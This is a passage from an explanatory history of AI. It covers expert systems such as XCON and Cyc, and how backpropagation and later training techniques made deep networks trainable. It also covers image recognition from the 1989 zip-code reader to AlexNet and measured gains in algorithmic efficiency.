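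XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the data and applies whichever rules fit. The facts were the components on the order and the partly completed layout. One rule, for instance, started a check for panel space when the program had chosen a certain circuit board to install, the board had no panel space yet and a suitable slot was free. Each rule changed the stored facts, which made other rules applicable, and a typical order took about 1,000 such steps. When several rules fitted, the engine usually preferred the one that matched more of the facts, on the assumption that it was written for that situation.

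In a formal test in late 1979, six experts examined XCON's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. Most were in details that the human editors did not work out. Digital began using the program regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, reported a saving of $25 million a year.

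The rule base grew as follows.

| Date | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 (prototype) | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980 (after a rewrite) | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

### The cost of handwritten knowledge

The prototype took about three months of one person's work and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had three times as many rules. Special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

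Experts could not simply recite this knowledge. McDermott showed them XCON's layouts, and when they spotted a mistake, discussing it brought out rules they had not thought to mention. For two parts of the task, the experts insisted they had told him everything relevant, so the team wrote ordinary procedures. The experts were wrong, and the team later had to replace the procedures with rules. Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and many came to see it as the main obstacle to building expert systems.

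Regular use exposed further gaps. Digital had expected XCON to get at least 90 percent of orders right, but between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent. The reports had five causes, in roughly equal numbers: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input mistakes and errors in the reporting itself. If the first three made up three-fifths of the reports, about a quarter of all orders revealed a fault in XCON's own data or rules. The formal test had found errors at a similar rate, 12 in 50 orders, and McDermott had corrected them all. But the new orders were more complex and kept including combinations nobody had considered.

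Rules also affect one another. Because the engine prefers more specific rules, a new rule can take over in situations that an older one used to handle correctly. With 250 rules there are about 31,000 pairs that might conflict, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most of these pairs never interacted, because XCON grouped its rules by subtask, and at 850 rules McDermott could still add major new abilities while changing almost none of the existing rules. At 6,200 rules this was no longer true. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that about half the rules changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

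Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of a system like XCON. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. The company later trained people for this work with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

The rules in expert systems often left out the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that this made the rules hard to understand and modify. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but no rule stated that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to use the drug anyway to save a child's life, but the program had no basis for making that exception.

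Expert systems were also unreliable outside the cases their developers had foreseen. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that rule-based systems often include no statement of the limits of their knowledge. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of a cholera patient, for whom MYCIN would have recommended two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before the treatment ended.

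Finally, XCON improved over 80,000 orders only because engineers studied its failures and edited it. McDermott blamed its increasingly convoluted rule base on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Some programs could learn, such as Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to DENDRAL that looked for new rules in the spectra of molecules with known structures. It found some useful ones for a small family of steroids. But it could only express rules in a vocabulary that chemists had supplied, much as a perceptron's designer supplied its features.

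### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed at the edges of their fields because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down what everyone knows, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it contained enough of this knowledge. In 1986 he estimated that the project would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work.

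*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that the project had taken 100 person-years and that its staff had written about a million statements by hand. That is about 40 per person per working day. By 2017 Cyc had some 24 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times the original estimate, and had taken about 2,000 person-years. It still did not learn mainly by reading. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reported that when the company behind Cyc began selling it more widely, staff prepared it for each customer by interviewing specialists and going through documents.

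Cyc could draw inferences that a narrow program would miss. In a search for insider trading, it inferred from an old organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other and so probably knew each other. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, also point out that Cyc can list every step behind a conclusion and the source of each fact it used. They recommend combining Cyc with language models, which lack this ability.

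*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says that Cyc's reception outside the company was lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Secrecy may explain why few researchers built on Cyc, but not why the company's own staff, with full access, still had to enter so much by hand after three decades.

### Would faster computers have helped?

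The people who built XCON did worry about speed. In late 1979 an average order took 2.5 minutes of processor time. Larger orders and new features doubled this to 5 minutes, and moving to one of Digital's VAX computers tripled it to 15. Digital wanted less than 2 minutes. The remedy was a more efficient inference engine. Early timings suggested it would configure an order in about 1.5 minutes on the same VAX, a tenfold speedup from software alone.

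By 2000 a good desktop processor was roughly a thousand times as fast as that VAX and could have run even the slow version of XCON in about a second. But given the same rules and the same customer's order, it would have produced the same layout, including any mistakes, because extra speed could not supply a missing rule or correct the description of a component.

A faster computer would only have made XCON finish sooner, but it can make a learning program more accurate, given suitable data and a training algorithm that works. In the same training time, the program can process more examples, make more corrections or adjust more weights, and each of these can change its answers without anyone writing a new rule. The perceptron's fixed features limited how much it could gain from extra speed.

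The hardware argument is stronger for programs that search. DENDRAL could examine more candidate molecules on a faster machine. Bobrow and colleagues found that systems that reasoned from first principles instead of experts' shortcuts were too slow for most practical problems on the computers of 1986. Similarly, Lenat and Marcus write that a logical language rich enough to express anything one can say in English makes the inference engine run much too slowly, so most systems use a simpler one.

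Even here, a thousandfold gain in speed may help little. If a program has three options at each step and cannot tell which is right, every additional step triples the number of paths to check. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only about six steps further ahead, since 3⁶ is 729. McDermott estimated that configuring an order involved about three possible paths at each of its 1,000 steps, which gives far too many combinations for any computer to search blindly. XCON could do the task because its rules, which had to come from people, nearly always identified the right next step.

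Cyc's staff were still entering knowledge by hand after four decades of improvements in hardware, even though, according to Lenat and Marcus, its developers had found ways to reason in a very expressive logic in real time. If speed had been the main obstacle, the project should have needed progressively less help from people.

### Commercial success and the end of the boom

Expert systems nevertheless did useful work in many companies. According to Time, IBM had 50 in use in the late 1980s and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and planned to have 2,000 by 1990. Du Pont's program director credited affordable technology, since even the most sophisticated systems by then ran on personal computers. Better hardware thus helped expert systems spread, though it did not improve their rules.

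The companies that specialized in expert systems did less well. Firms such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", which had an inference engine but an empty rule base. Filling the rule base was most of the expense, so customers wanted products that already contained their industry's knowledge. Other firms, including Symbolics, sold workstations built to run Lisp, the language of most AI programs. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo overtook them, so faster computers hurt this part of the industry. According to Senator, none of the four best-known expert-system companies still exists.

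The term "expert system" also became less common. At the main conference for AI programs in practical use, the word "expert" appeared in the titles of seven of 22 papers in 1990 and only one of 17 in 1995. But titles are a poor measure of use, because many of the techniques had moved into ordinary software. Oracle and other makers of database systems added rule processing to their products, which was often more practical for large organizations than a separate expert system. For example, several airline employees may handle the same reservation over several days, using a shared record in the database, so a rule about reservations has to work there too.

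## How networks with many layers became trainable

Most researchers of the 1960s could not tell how much each hidden unit contributed to a wrong answer. Rosenblatt chose partly at random which hidden units to change, and Widrow changed the unit whose output was easiest to flip. Backpropagation instead calculates how much a slight change in each hidden unit's output would raise or lower the loss.

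Like Amari's method of 1967, the calculation needs units whose output changes smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold. The usual choice in the 1980s was the sigmoid, which turns a sum *s* into 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) and rises gradually from 0 to 1. When the unit's output is *h*, the sigmoid's slope is *h*(1 − *h*), which is never more than 0.25.

### One correction on XOR

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units A and B, and one output unit, all sigmoid. Each unit also adds a trainable constant, its bias, which does the work of a threshold. The starting values here are chosen for easy arithmetic:

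| Unit | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 from *x*₁, 1 from *x*₂ | 0 |
| B | −1 from *x*₁, 1 from *x*₂ | 0 |
| Output | 2 from A, −1 from B | −1 |

Suppose both inputs are on, so the correct XOR output is 0. A's sum is 2 and its output is 0.881. B's sum is 0 and its output is 0.5. The output unit's sum is 2 × 0.881 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.262, which the sigmoid turns into 0.565. The loss, half the squared error, is 0.160.

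How should the weight from *x*₁ to A change? It affects the loss only through a chain of other quantities, and the chain rule of calculus gives the overall effect as the product of the effects along the chain:

| Link in the chain | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| From the weight to A's sum | 1 (the value of *x*₁) |
| From A's sum to A's output | 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 |
| From A's output to the output unit's sum | 2 (the weight between them) |
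| From that sum to the final output | 0.565 × 0.435 = 0.246 |
| From the final output to the loss | 0.565 (output minus right answer) |

The product is 0.029. Raising the weight would raise the loss, so gradient descent lowers the weight from 1 to 0.971, using a step size of 1.

The last two rates in the table multiply to 0.139 and appear in the chain for every weight in the network, so backpropagation calculates their product once, at the output unit, and passes it backward. A receives it multiplied by 2 and B receives it multiplied by −1, the weights that connect them to the output. The minus sign means that B, which lowers the output, should have been more active, so its incoming weights rise by 0.035. In a larger network, a hidden unit adds up the values passed back from all the units it feeds.

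Changing all nine weights and biases in this way lowers the output from 0.565 to 0.484, just below one half, which makes the answer correct. But the four cases share the same weights. When only *x*₂ is on, the output should be 1, and the correction lowers it from 0.433 to 0.358. Training has to go through all the cases repeatedly until the corrections balance, and it usually produces a network that computes XOR. It can also get stuck at weights that no small change improves. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, found this to be a serious problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

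### What the backward pass saves

One can also find the slope for a weight by changing the weight slightly, running the network again and measuring the change in the loss. Correcting all *W* weights once then takes *W* + 1 forward passes. Minsky once built a learning machine that worked this way, estimating one slope per cycle. In *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu thinks this explains why the machine never learned and why it put Minsky off the whole approach.

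Backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass. By a rule of thumb, the two passes together take six operations per weight, two of them in the forward pass, so backpropagation takes as much computation as three forward passes, however large the network is. Nudging each weight in turn to measure its effect takes about one forward pass per weight. For a network of 60 million weights, about the size of AlexNet, nudging therefore takes about 20 million times as much computation as backpropagation. A correction that takes one second with backpropagation would take more than seven months by nudging.

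*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) gives the general result for any calculation built from simple steps. If the steps are only additions and multiplications, finding the slopes takes at most about three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself. This holds because the calculation produces a single number, the loss. Finding the slopes of 1,000 separate outputs could take 1,000 times as much computation. The backward pass also uses the output of every unit from the forward pass, so the computer has to store these outputs, which takes memory, or calculate them again.

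### Features that nobody designed

Rumelhart and colleagues also helped revive neural networks by showing that the hidden units came to represent something useful. They trained one network to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, which no perceptron connected directly to the inputs can do. After 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns, the network solved the problem with two hidden units. The weights on each side of the middle had sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, with opposite signs on opposite sides, so the two sides cancelled exactly only when the pattern was symmetrical.

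In another experiment, the network learned relationships such as father, aunt and nephew in two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same structure. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. Yet one hidden unit came to separate the English from the Italians, and another encoded a person's generation. A perceptron with fixed features could not have developed these distinctions. Trained on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right, though this was a very small test.

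### Sixteen years from thesis to demonstration

The mathematics was much older than 1986. In the early 1960s, control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson passed slopes backward through the stages of a process to find the best way to steer it. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, credits the first efficient version for arbitrary networks of calculations to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors in a long calculation affect its result, which is the same problem as finding how each unit affects the loss. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) calls the two procedures essentially equivalent. But the thesis was in Finnish and did not mention neural networks, and Linnainmaa published nothing from it in English until 1976.

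Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out the method for layered networks around 1971. By Werbos's account, which Liu quotes, the thesis committee first doubted that it worked and later found it too simple for a doctorate. Minsky declined to help because biologists held that a neuron's output was either 0 or 1. Werbos's 1974 thesis used the method to fit a forecasting model of nationalism, and a paper applying it to neural networks appeared only in 1982. That year the psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered it while trying to extend the Widrow-Hoff rule to several layers. David Parker and Yann LeCun each also developed a version.

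Even Hinton objected when Rumelhart explained backpropagation to him. He argued that hidden units that started out identical would stay identical, a problem that random starting weights prevent, and that training would get stuck. He then spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine. It turned out to be even slower than backpropagation, which he finally programmed over a weekend.

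Minsky later said that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow for a method that typically needed 100,000 repetitions. This is doubtful for small demonstrations. The symmetry network had only 17 weights and biases, and training it took about 9 million operations in total, which a large computer of the mid-1960s could have done in a few minutes. The bigger obstacle seems to have been that researchers thought of neurons as on-off switches. Minsky's explanation is more plausible for applications that could compete with other methods, because those needed far more computing.

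### The priority dispute

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has led a Swiss laboratory since the 1990s, has long accused Hinton and others of accepting credit for earlier work by other researchers. In 2020 Hinton replied that press reports naming him as backpropagation's inventor were "completely wrong", according to Synced (2020). The dispute resumed in October 2024, when Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics, mainly for other kinds of network.

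The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) states that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" backpropagation, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. It gives more weight to their demonstration that networks with hidden layers could learn tasks impossible without them. Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a March 2025 reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), which announced a discussion of the prize. He accepts the committee's citations on backpropagation but objects that the laureates, and for the most part the committee, left out Ivakhnenko's layered networks and Amari's work on training hidden layers. Others would put Werbos first. Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* includes the argument that Werbos's poor marketing does not diminish his claim to priority.

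The parties agree on most of the dates but disagree about what deserves credit. Liu separates priority from influence, arguing that Linnainmaa was early but almost unread, Rumelhart was late but ensured the method was remembered, and Werbos has some claim to both priority and influence. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that better scholarship might have found the precursors, but that nobody had done much with them. The calculation existed by 1970, but nobody showed the field what it could do with hidden layers until the mid-1980s, which matters when judging what modern AI owes to the 1960s.

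### Why depth still failed

Backpropagation worked well with one or two hidden layers. With more, training often stalled, and Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. Each layer multiplies the error signal passing back through it by a weight and by the slope of a unit's activation function. In the XOR example, the signal shrank from 0.139 at the output unit to 0.029 at unit A, even though the weight between them was 2.

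In a chain of ten sigmoid layers with one unit each and weights of 1, the error signal reaching the first layer is at most 0.25¹⁰ of the original, or about one millionth, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. The last layer's weights learn while the first layer's barely change. The network is then not much better than Rosenblatt's, because it has trained weights at the end and nearly random features before them.

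Larger weights do not reliably help, because they push the sums toward the flat ends of the sigmoid. If a unit receives an input of 1 through a weight of 4, its slope is only 0.018, and the signal shrinks to 4 × 0.018 = 0.07 of its size, which is smaller than before. If the factors exceed 1, the signal grows instead. A factor of 1.5 per layer makes it about 600 million times larger over 50 layers, and the weights change erratically.

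Hochreiter was mainly concerned with recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step, so a network processing 50 steps behaves like one with 50 layers. This led him and Schmidhuber to design the LSTM, a network for sequences, in 1997, but a solution for ordinary deep networks came later.

### Pretraining one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around the problem by training the layers one at a time. The first layer learned to model patterns in its input, without labels. Its outputs then served as the input for training the second layer, and so on. Because each layer had its own training objective, no signal had to travel through the whole stack. A final round of training adjusted all the layers together, starting from weights that already captured structure in the pictures. Other versions of the method used backpropagation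 for this last step.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.25 percent of the digits, compared with about 1.5 percent for the ordinary backpropagation networks they tested it against. The gain was modest, but it persuaded many researchers that deep networks were worth trying again. The Nobel Committee for Physics calls the work a milestone and adds that other methods later achieved the same performance without this kind of pretraining.

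Using faster hardware was one of those methods. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory trained a network with five hidden layers by plain backpropagation on a graphics processor and reduced the error on the same digits to 0.35 percent. Analytics India Magazine reports that Schmidhuber cites such results to argue that important applications never needed pretraining. They are among the best evidence that computing power could overcome a weakness in the method. But the team also trained on a stream of slightly distorted copies of the digits, so part of the improvement came from more varied data. Five hidden layers are also few enough for some of the error signal to get through, whereas fifty are too many.

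### Starting weights and rectified units

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2010 that much of the difficulty in training deep networks came from their initial weights. If a unit adds up *n* independent inputs, the typical size of its sum is √*n* times the typical weight times the typical input. With 1,000 inputs and weights of about 0.01, the signal shrinks to 0.32 of its size at each layer, and after ten layers to one hundred-thousandth. Weights of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, keep it constant. The same reasoning applies to the signal going backward, so Glorot and Bengio chose initial weights that were a compromise between the two directions. In a network with five hidden layers that classified pictures of simple shapes, this change cut the error from 27 to 16 percent without any extra computing.

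Rectified units avoid the problem of small slopes. A rectified unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is on. Along a path through ten units that are on, the slopes multiply the signal by 1¹⁰ instead of 0.25¹⁰, so only the weights can shrink or enlarge it. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in a model of vision in 1969. A unit that is off passes no signal back, and one that is off for every example stops learning, but in practice enough units stay on for the network to learn.

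Glorot, Bordes and Bengio tested these units in 2011 on photographs of toys, with and without layer-by-layer pretraining:

| Hidden units | Error without pretraining | Error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth S-shaped (tanh) | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| Rectified | 16.4% | 16.5% |

Pretraining helped networks built from the older units but not those built from rectified units. When labeled examples were plentiful, the simpler rectified unit therefore made the elaborate pretraining procedure of 2006 unnecessary.

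### Batch normalization

Good starting weights keep the signals at a sensible size only at first, because training changes the weights. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google proposed batch normalization, which corrects the size throughout training. It uses the batches in which training usually processes examples. For each unit, it subtracts the batch mean from the unit's sums and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a trainable scale and shift. If all the weights into a unit grow tenfold, the normalized sums stay the same.

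With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy's image-recognition network reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. The saving in compute was somewhat less than fourteenfold, because each step took a little longer. Part of the saving came from taking larger steps, which did not work with the old network. The result has held up better than Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation, which was that the method keeps each layer's inputs stable. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology destabilized the inputs after normalizing them, and the network still trained faster than one without normalization. They argued that the method makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so that large steps are safer.

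### Residual connections

By 2015 networks of 20 or 30 layers could be trained, but adding more layers made them worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft measured an error of 27.9 percent for a plain network with 18 layers and 28.5 percent for one with 34. The deeper network also did worse on the photographs it was trained on, so memorizing them did not explain its higher error. In principle it should have been at least as good, since the extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged, but training failed to find even that solution.

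Kaiming He and colleagues made residual connections the default. A residual connection adds a layer's input *x* to its output, so the result is *x* + *F*(*x*), and the layer only has to learn the correction *F*. The slope becomes 1 plus the slope of *F*. If *F* has a slope of 0.1, ten plain layers shrink the signal to 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, while ten residual layers multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0 percent, and the team later trained a 152-layer network.

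Vanishing gradients do not fully explain why deep networks were hard to train. The plain 34-layer network used batch normalization, and He and colleagues found that its gradients had not vanished. Residual connections seem to also make good solutions easier to reach, but the experiment did not show why.

Rumelhart and colleagues had already allowed connections that skip layers in 1986, and Liu finds something similar in one of Rosenblatt's diagrams from 1962. The closest precursor to the residual network was the highway network, which Schmidhuber's laboratory introduced in May 2015, seven months before the residual network. Highway networks use trainable gates to control how much of the input bypasses a layer.

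### The Adam optimizer

Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every weight, but slopes in different layers may differ a thousandfold, so a step size that suits the last layer can be far too small for the first. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in December 2014 to scale the step separately for each weight. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent slopes and a running average *v* of their squares. Apart from small technical corrections, it moves the weight by *r* × *m*/√*v*, where *r* is the step size.

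If one weight's slope is steadily 0.001 and another's is steadily 1, *m*/√*v* is 1 for both, so they move equally far. If a slope keeps changing sign, *m* stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. The averaging in *m* resembles an acceleration method that Rumelhart and colleagues had already used. Dividing by √*v* compensates for signals that have shrunk on the way back through the layers, but it cannot restore information lost in noise.

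Kingma and Ba found that Adam trained several kinds of network at least as fast as the alternatives, but its advantage depends on the task. In 2017 Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that carefully tuned plain gradient descent often did better on new examples, particularly images. Adam's advantage has been much clearer for language models.

### What remains in use

The lasting fixes for training deep networks add little arithmetic, and a 1990 computer could have run any of them on a small network. Finding out which ones worked took many training runs, which faster machines made practical. The leading companies publish few details of their newest models, but openly released models and standard software give a fairly clear picture of which fixes are in use in 2026.

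| Repair | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | Dropped. The "pretraining" of language models trains all layers together. |
| Scaled starting weights | Standard, with many variants. |
| Rectified units | Common in image networks. Most language models use smoother relatives. |
| Batch normalization | Common in image networks. Language models normalize within each example instead of across a batch. |
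| Residual connections | In nearly every large model. |
| Adam | Still the usual choice, mostly in a variant called AdamW. |

Of these methods, only Adam has a serious challenger, a newer optimizer called Muon. Muon adjusts a layer's whole grid of weights together, whereas Adam scales the update to each weight separately. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights.

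## Image recognition since 1989

Image recognition offers some of the best tests of what better methods contributed, because researchers can still train old networks and compare them with newer ones on the same kind of pictures. One of the oldest networks they have retrained this way read handwritten zip codes.

### A digit reader from 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used digits from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors had already found the zip codes and separated the digits, and a program scaled each digit to a 16 by 16 grid of grayscale pixels. The team trained its neural network on 7,291 digits and tested it on another 2,007.

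An ordinary hidden unit has a separate weight for every pixel. The digit reader instead used convolution, which slides one small set of weights across the picture and records the weighted sum at each position. For example, sliding the weights −1 and 1 along a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The 1 marks the start of a stroke and the −1 marks its end. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, both marks move with it.

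The recorded sums pass through a smooth activation function to form a feature map, a grid of units that use the same weights to detect the same feature in different places. Backpropagation finds how the loss depends on each shared weight by adding up that weight's effects at every position, so training still determines the feature.

The first hidden layer had 12 feature maps of 64 units, and each unit took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Giving each of the 768 units its own weight for every pixel in the image would have required 196,608 weights. Instead, all the units in a map shared one set of 25 weights, so the layer needed only 300, plus a bias for each unit. A second convolutional layer combined features from the first, and two fully connected layers then produced ten outputs, one per digit. The whole network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 trainable weights and biases.

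Le Cun, Boser and colleagues explained in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) that a feature detector useful in one part of a picture is likely to be useful elsewhere. This idea addressed Rosenblatt's complaint that a perceptron had to learn the same shape again in each part of its grid. The network's layout resembled the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima had described in 1980 but had not trained with backpropagation.

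Training took 23 passes through the digits and three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 102 of the test digits, or 5.0 percent. An ordinary network with one hidden layer and slightly more weights misread 8.1 percent after training on the same digits, so the convolutional layout cut errors by more than a third without extra data. The laboratory's previous system, whose first layers used weights laboriously designed by hand, did slightly worse than the new one.

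### The same network in 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit reader in modern software. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a later standard collection, to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same numbers of training and test examples as in 1989. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times faster than the original. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes, compared with the original's 102, probably because of the substitute digits and details that the 1989 paper left out rather than the faster computer.

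Karpathy then introduced modern methods one after another, keeping the number of training digits and the basic layout fixed. Each row of this table includes the changes above it:

| Change | Passes | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 methods) | 23 | 82 |
| A loss based on the probability given to the right digit | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 23 | 72 |
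| Shifting training digits by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Like shifting the digits, it reduces overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Dropout and the shifted digits accounted for most of the improvement. Karpathy found that neither extra passes nor rectified units helped much on their own.

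Together the new methods removed about 60 percent of the mistakes. They also nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have risen from three days to 12 on the 1989 workstation. Researchers in 1989 could have waited that long, so in this case a lack of ideas limited them more than a lack of computing power.

More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits, the network made 54 mistakes using the 1989 methods and 24 with the modern methods added. The modern methods removed 50 mistakes when added before the extra data and 30 when added after it. Averaged over the two orders, the methods account for 40 of the 58 mistakes removed and the data for 18.

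Computing power also contributed, which that split does not show. The run with 50,000 digits and the old methods took 100 passes, so the network processed about 30 times as many examples as in the original training. This would have taken three months on the Sun workstation. Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements at this point and concluded that he would need a larger network and a bigger computer to go much further.

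### AlexNet

Photographs are much harder to classify than digits, and until about 2010 most collections of labeled photographs held only tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, grew to about 15 million pictures. The team gathered them from the web and paid online workers to label them. An annual competition used 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test pictures where the right category was not among a program's five best guesses.

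*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet. The network followed the same plan as the digit reader, with five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones, but had 60 million weights. The team's entry in the 2012 competition had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also been trained on the full 15 million pictures. A single network trained only on the competition's pictures had an error of about 18.2 percent. So roughly eight of the eleven points separating the two entries came from the network itself, and three from averaging and extra data.

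The runner-up had the same 1.2 million pictures but relied on features designed by people, so a large dataset alone was not enough to produce AlexNet's result. AlexNet still needed the large dataset, because a network with 60 million weights can easily memorize a small one. Even with 1.2 million pictures, it overfitted badly unless the team used dropout and trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies.

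Hardware mattered just as much. Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. The usual rule of six operations per connection per example gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the digit reader, about seven million times less. At the speed the Sun workstation achieved on the digits, training AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years. Two graphics cards made for video games did it in five to six days. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network between them.

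Rectified units were part of what made this training time possible. In a smaller test, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured several other choices, using pictures from the 2010 competition:

| Change | Drop in first-guess error (points) | Drop in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
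| Two cards, instead of one card and half as many feature detectors per convolutional layer | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling each unit's output by the activity of neighboring units | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Summarizing overlapping areas of each feature map instead of separate ones | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Varying the colors of training pictures | more than 1 | not reported |

Removing any one of the middle layers raised the first-guess error by about 2 points. On the same pictures, AlexNet's first-guess error was 37.5 percent, 8.2 points below the best earlier published result. The ablations don't show how much each technique contributed to this lead, because the team reported no error figures for AlexNet without dropout or random cropping, and the effects it did measure may not add up to the total. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford found in 2014 that one of the techniques it had measured, scaling by neighboring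 units, did not improve their deeper networks.

### How much less compute AlexNet's accuracy needs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, arrived at the 44-fold saving between 2012 and 2019 by training later networks on the same ImageNet pictures until they reached AlexNet's accuracy, a top-5 error of 20.9 percent in their own version. For each network, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes. The networks that set records for efficiency included these:

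| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as much compute as AlexNet for each pass through the training pictures, but far fewer passes. EfficientNet reached the target in four passes, whereas AlexNet needed 90, so most of EfficientNet's saving in compute came from learning more in each pass.

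Hernandez and Brown credited the efficiency gains to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections, automated searches for good network layouts and better choices of size. They tested only a few of these directly. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, to a size better suited to the target made it 2.1 times as efficient. They could not get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalization, though they suspected carefully chosen starting weights would have helped.

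The figure of 44 depends on several choices. AlexNet was within half a point of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and counting only those would reduce the gain to 30. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the step size gradually for the newer networks but in sudden drops for AlexNet, as in the original paper. The gradual lowering often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The figure also excludes the compute spent searching for EfficientNet's layout. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, acknowledged that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final training run and the compute used to develop a network.

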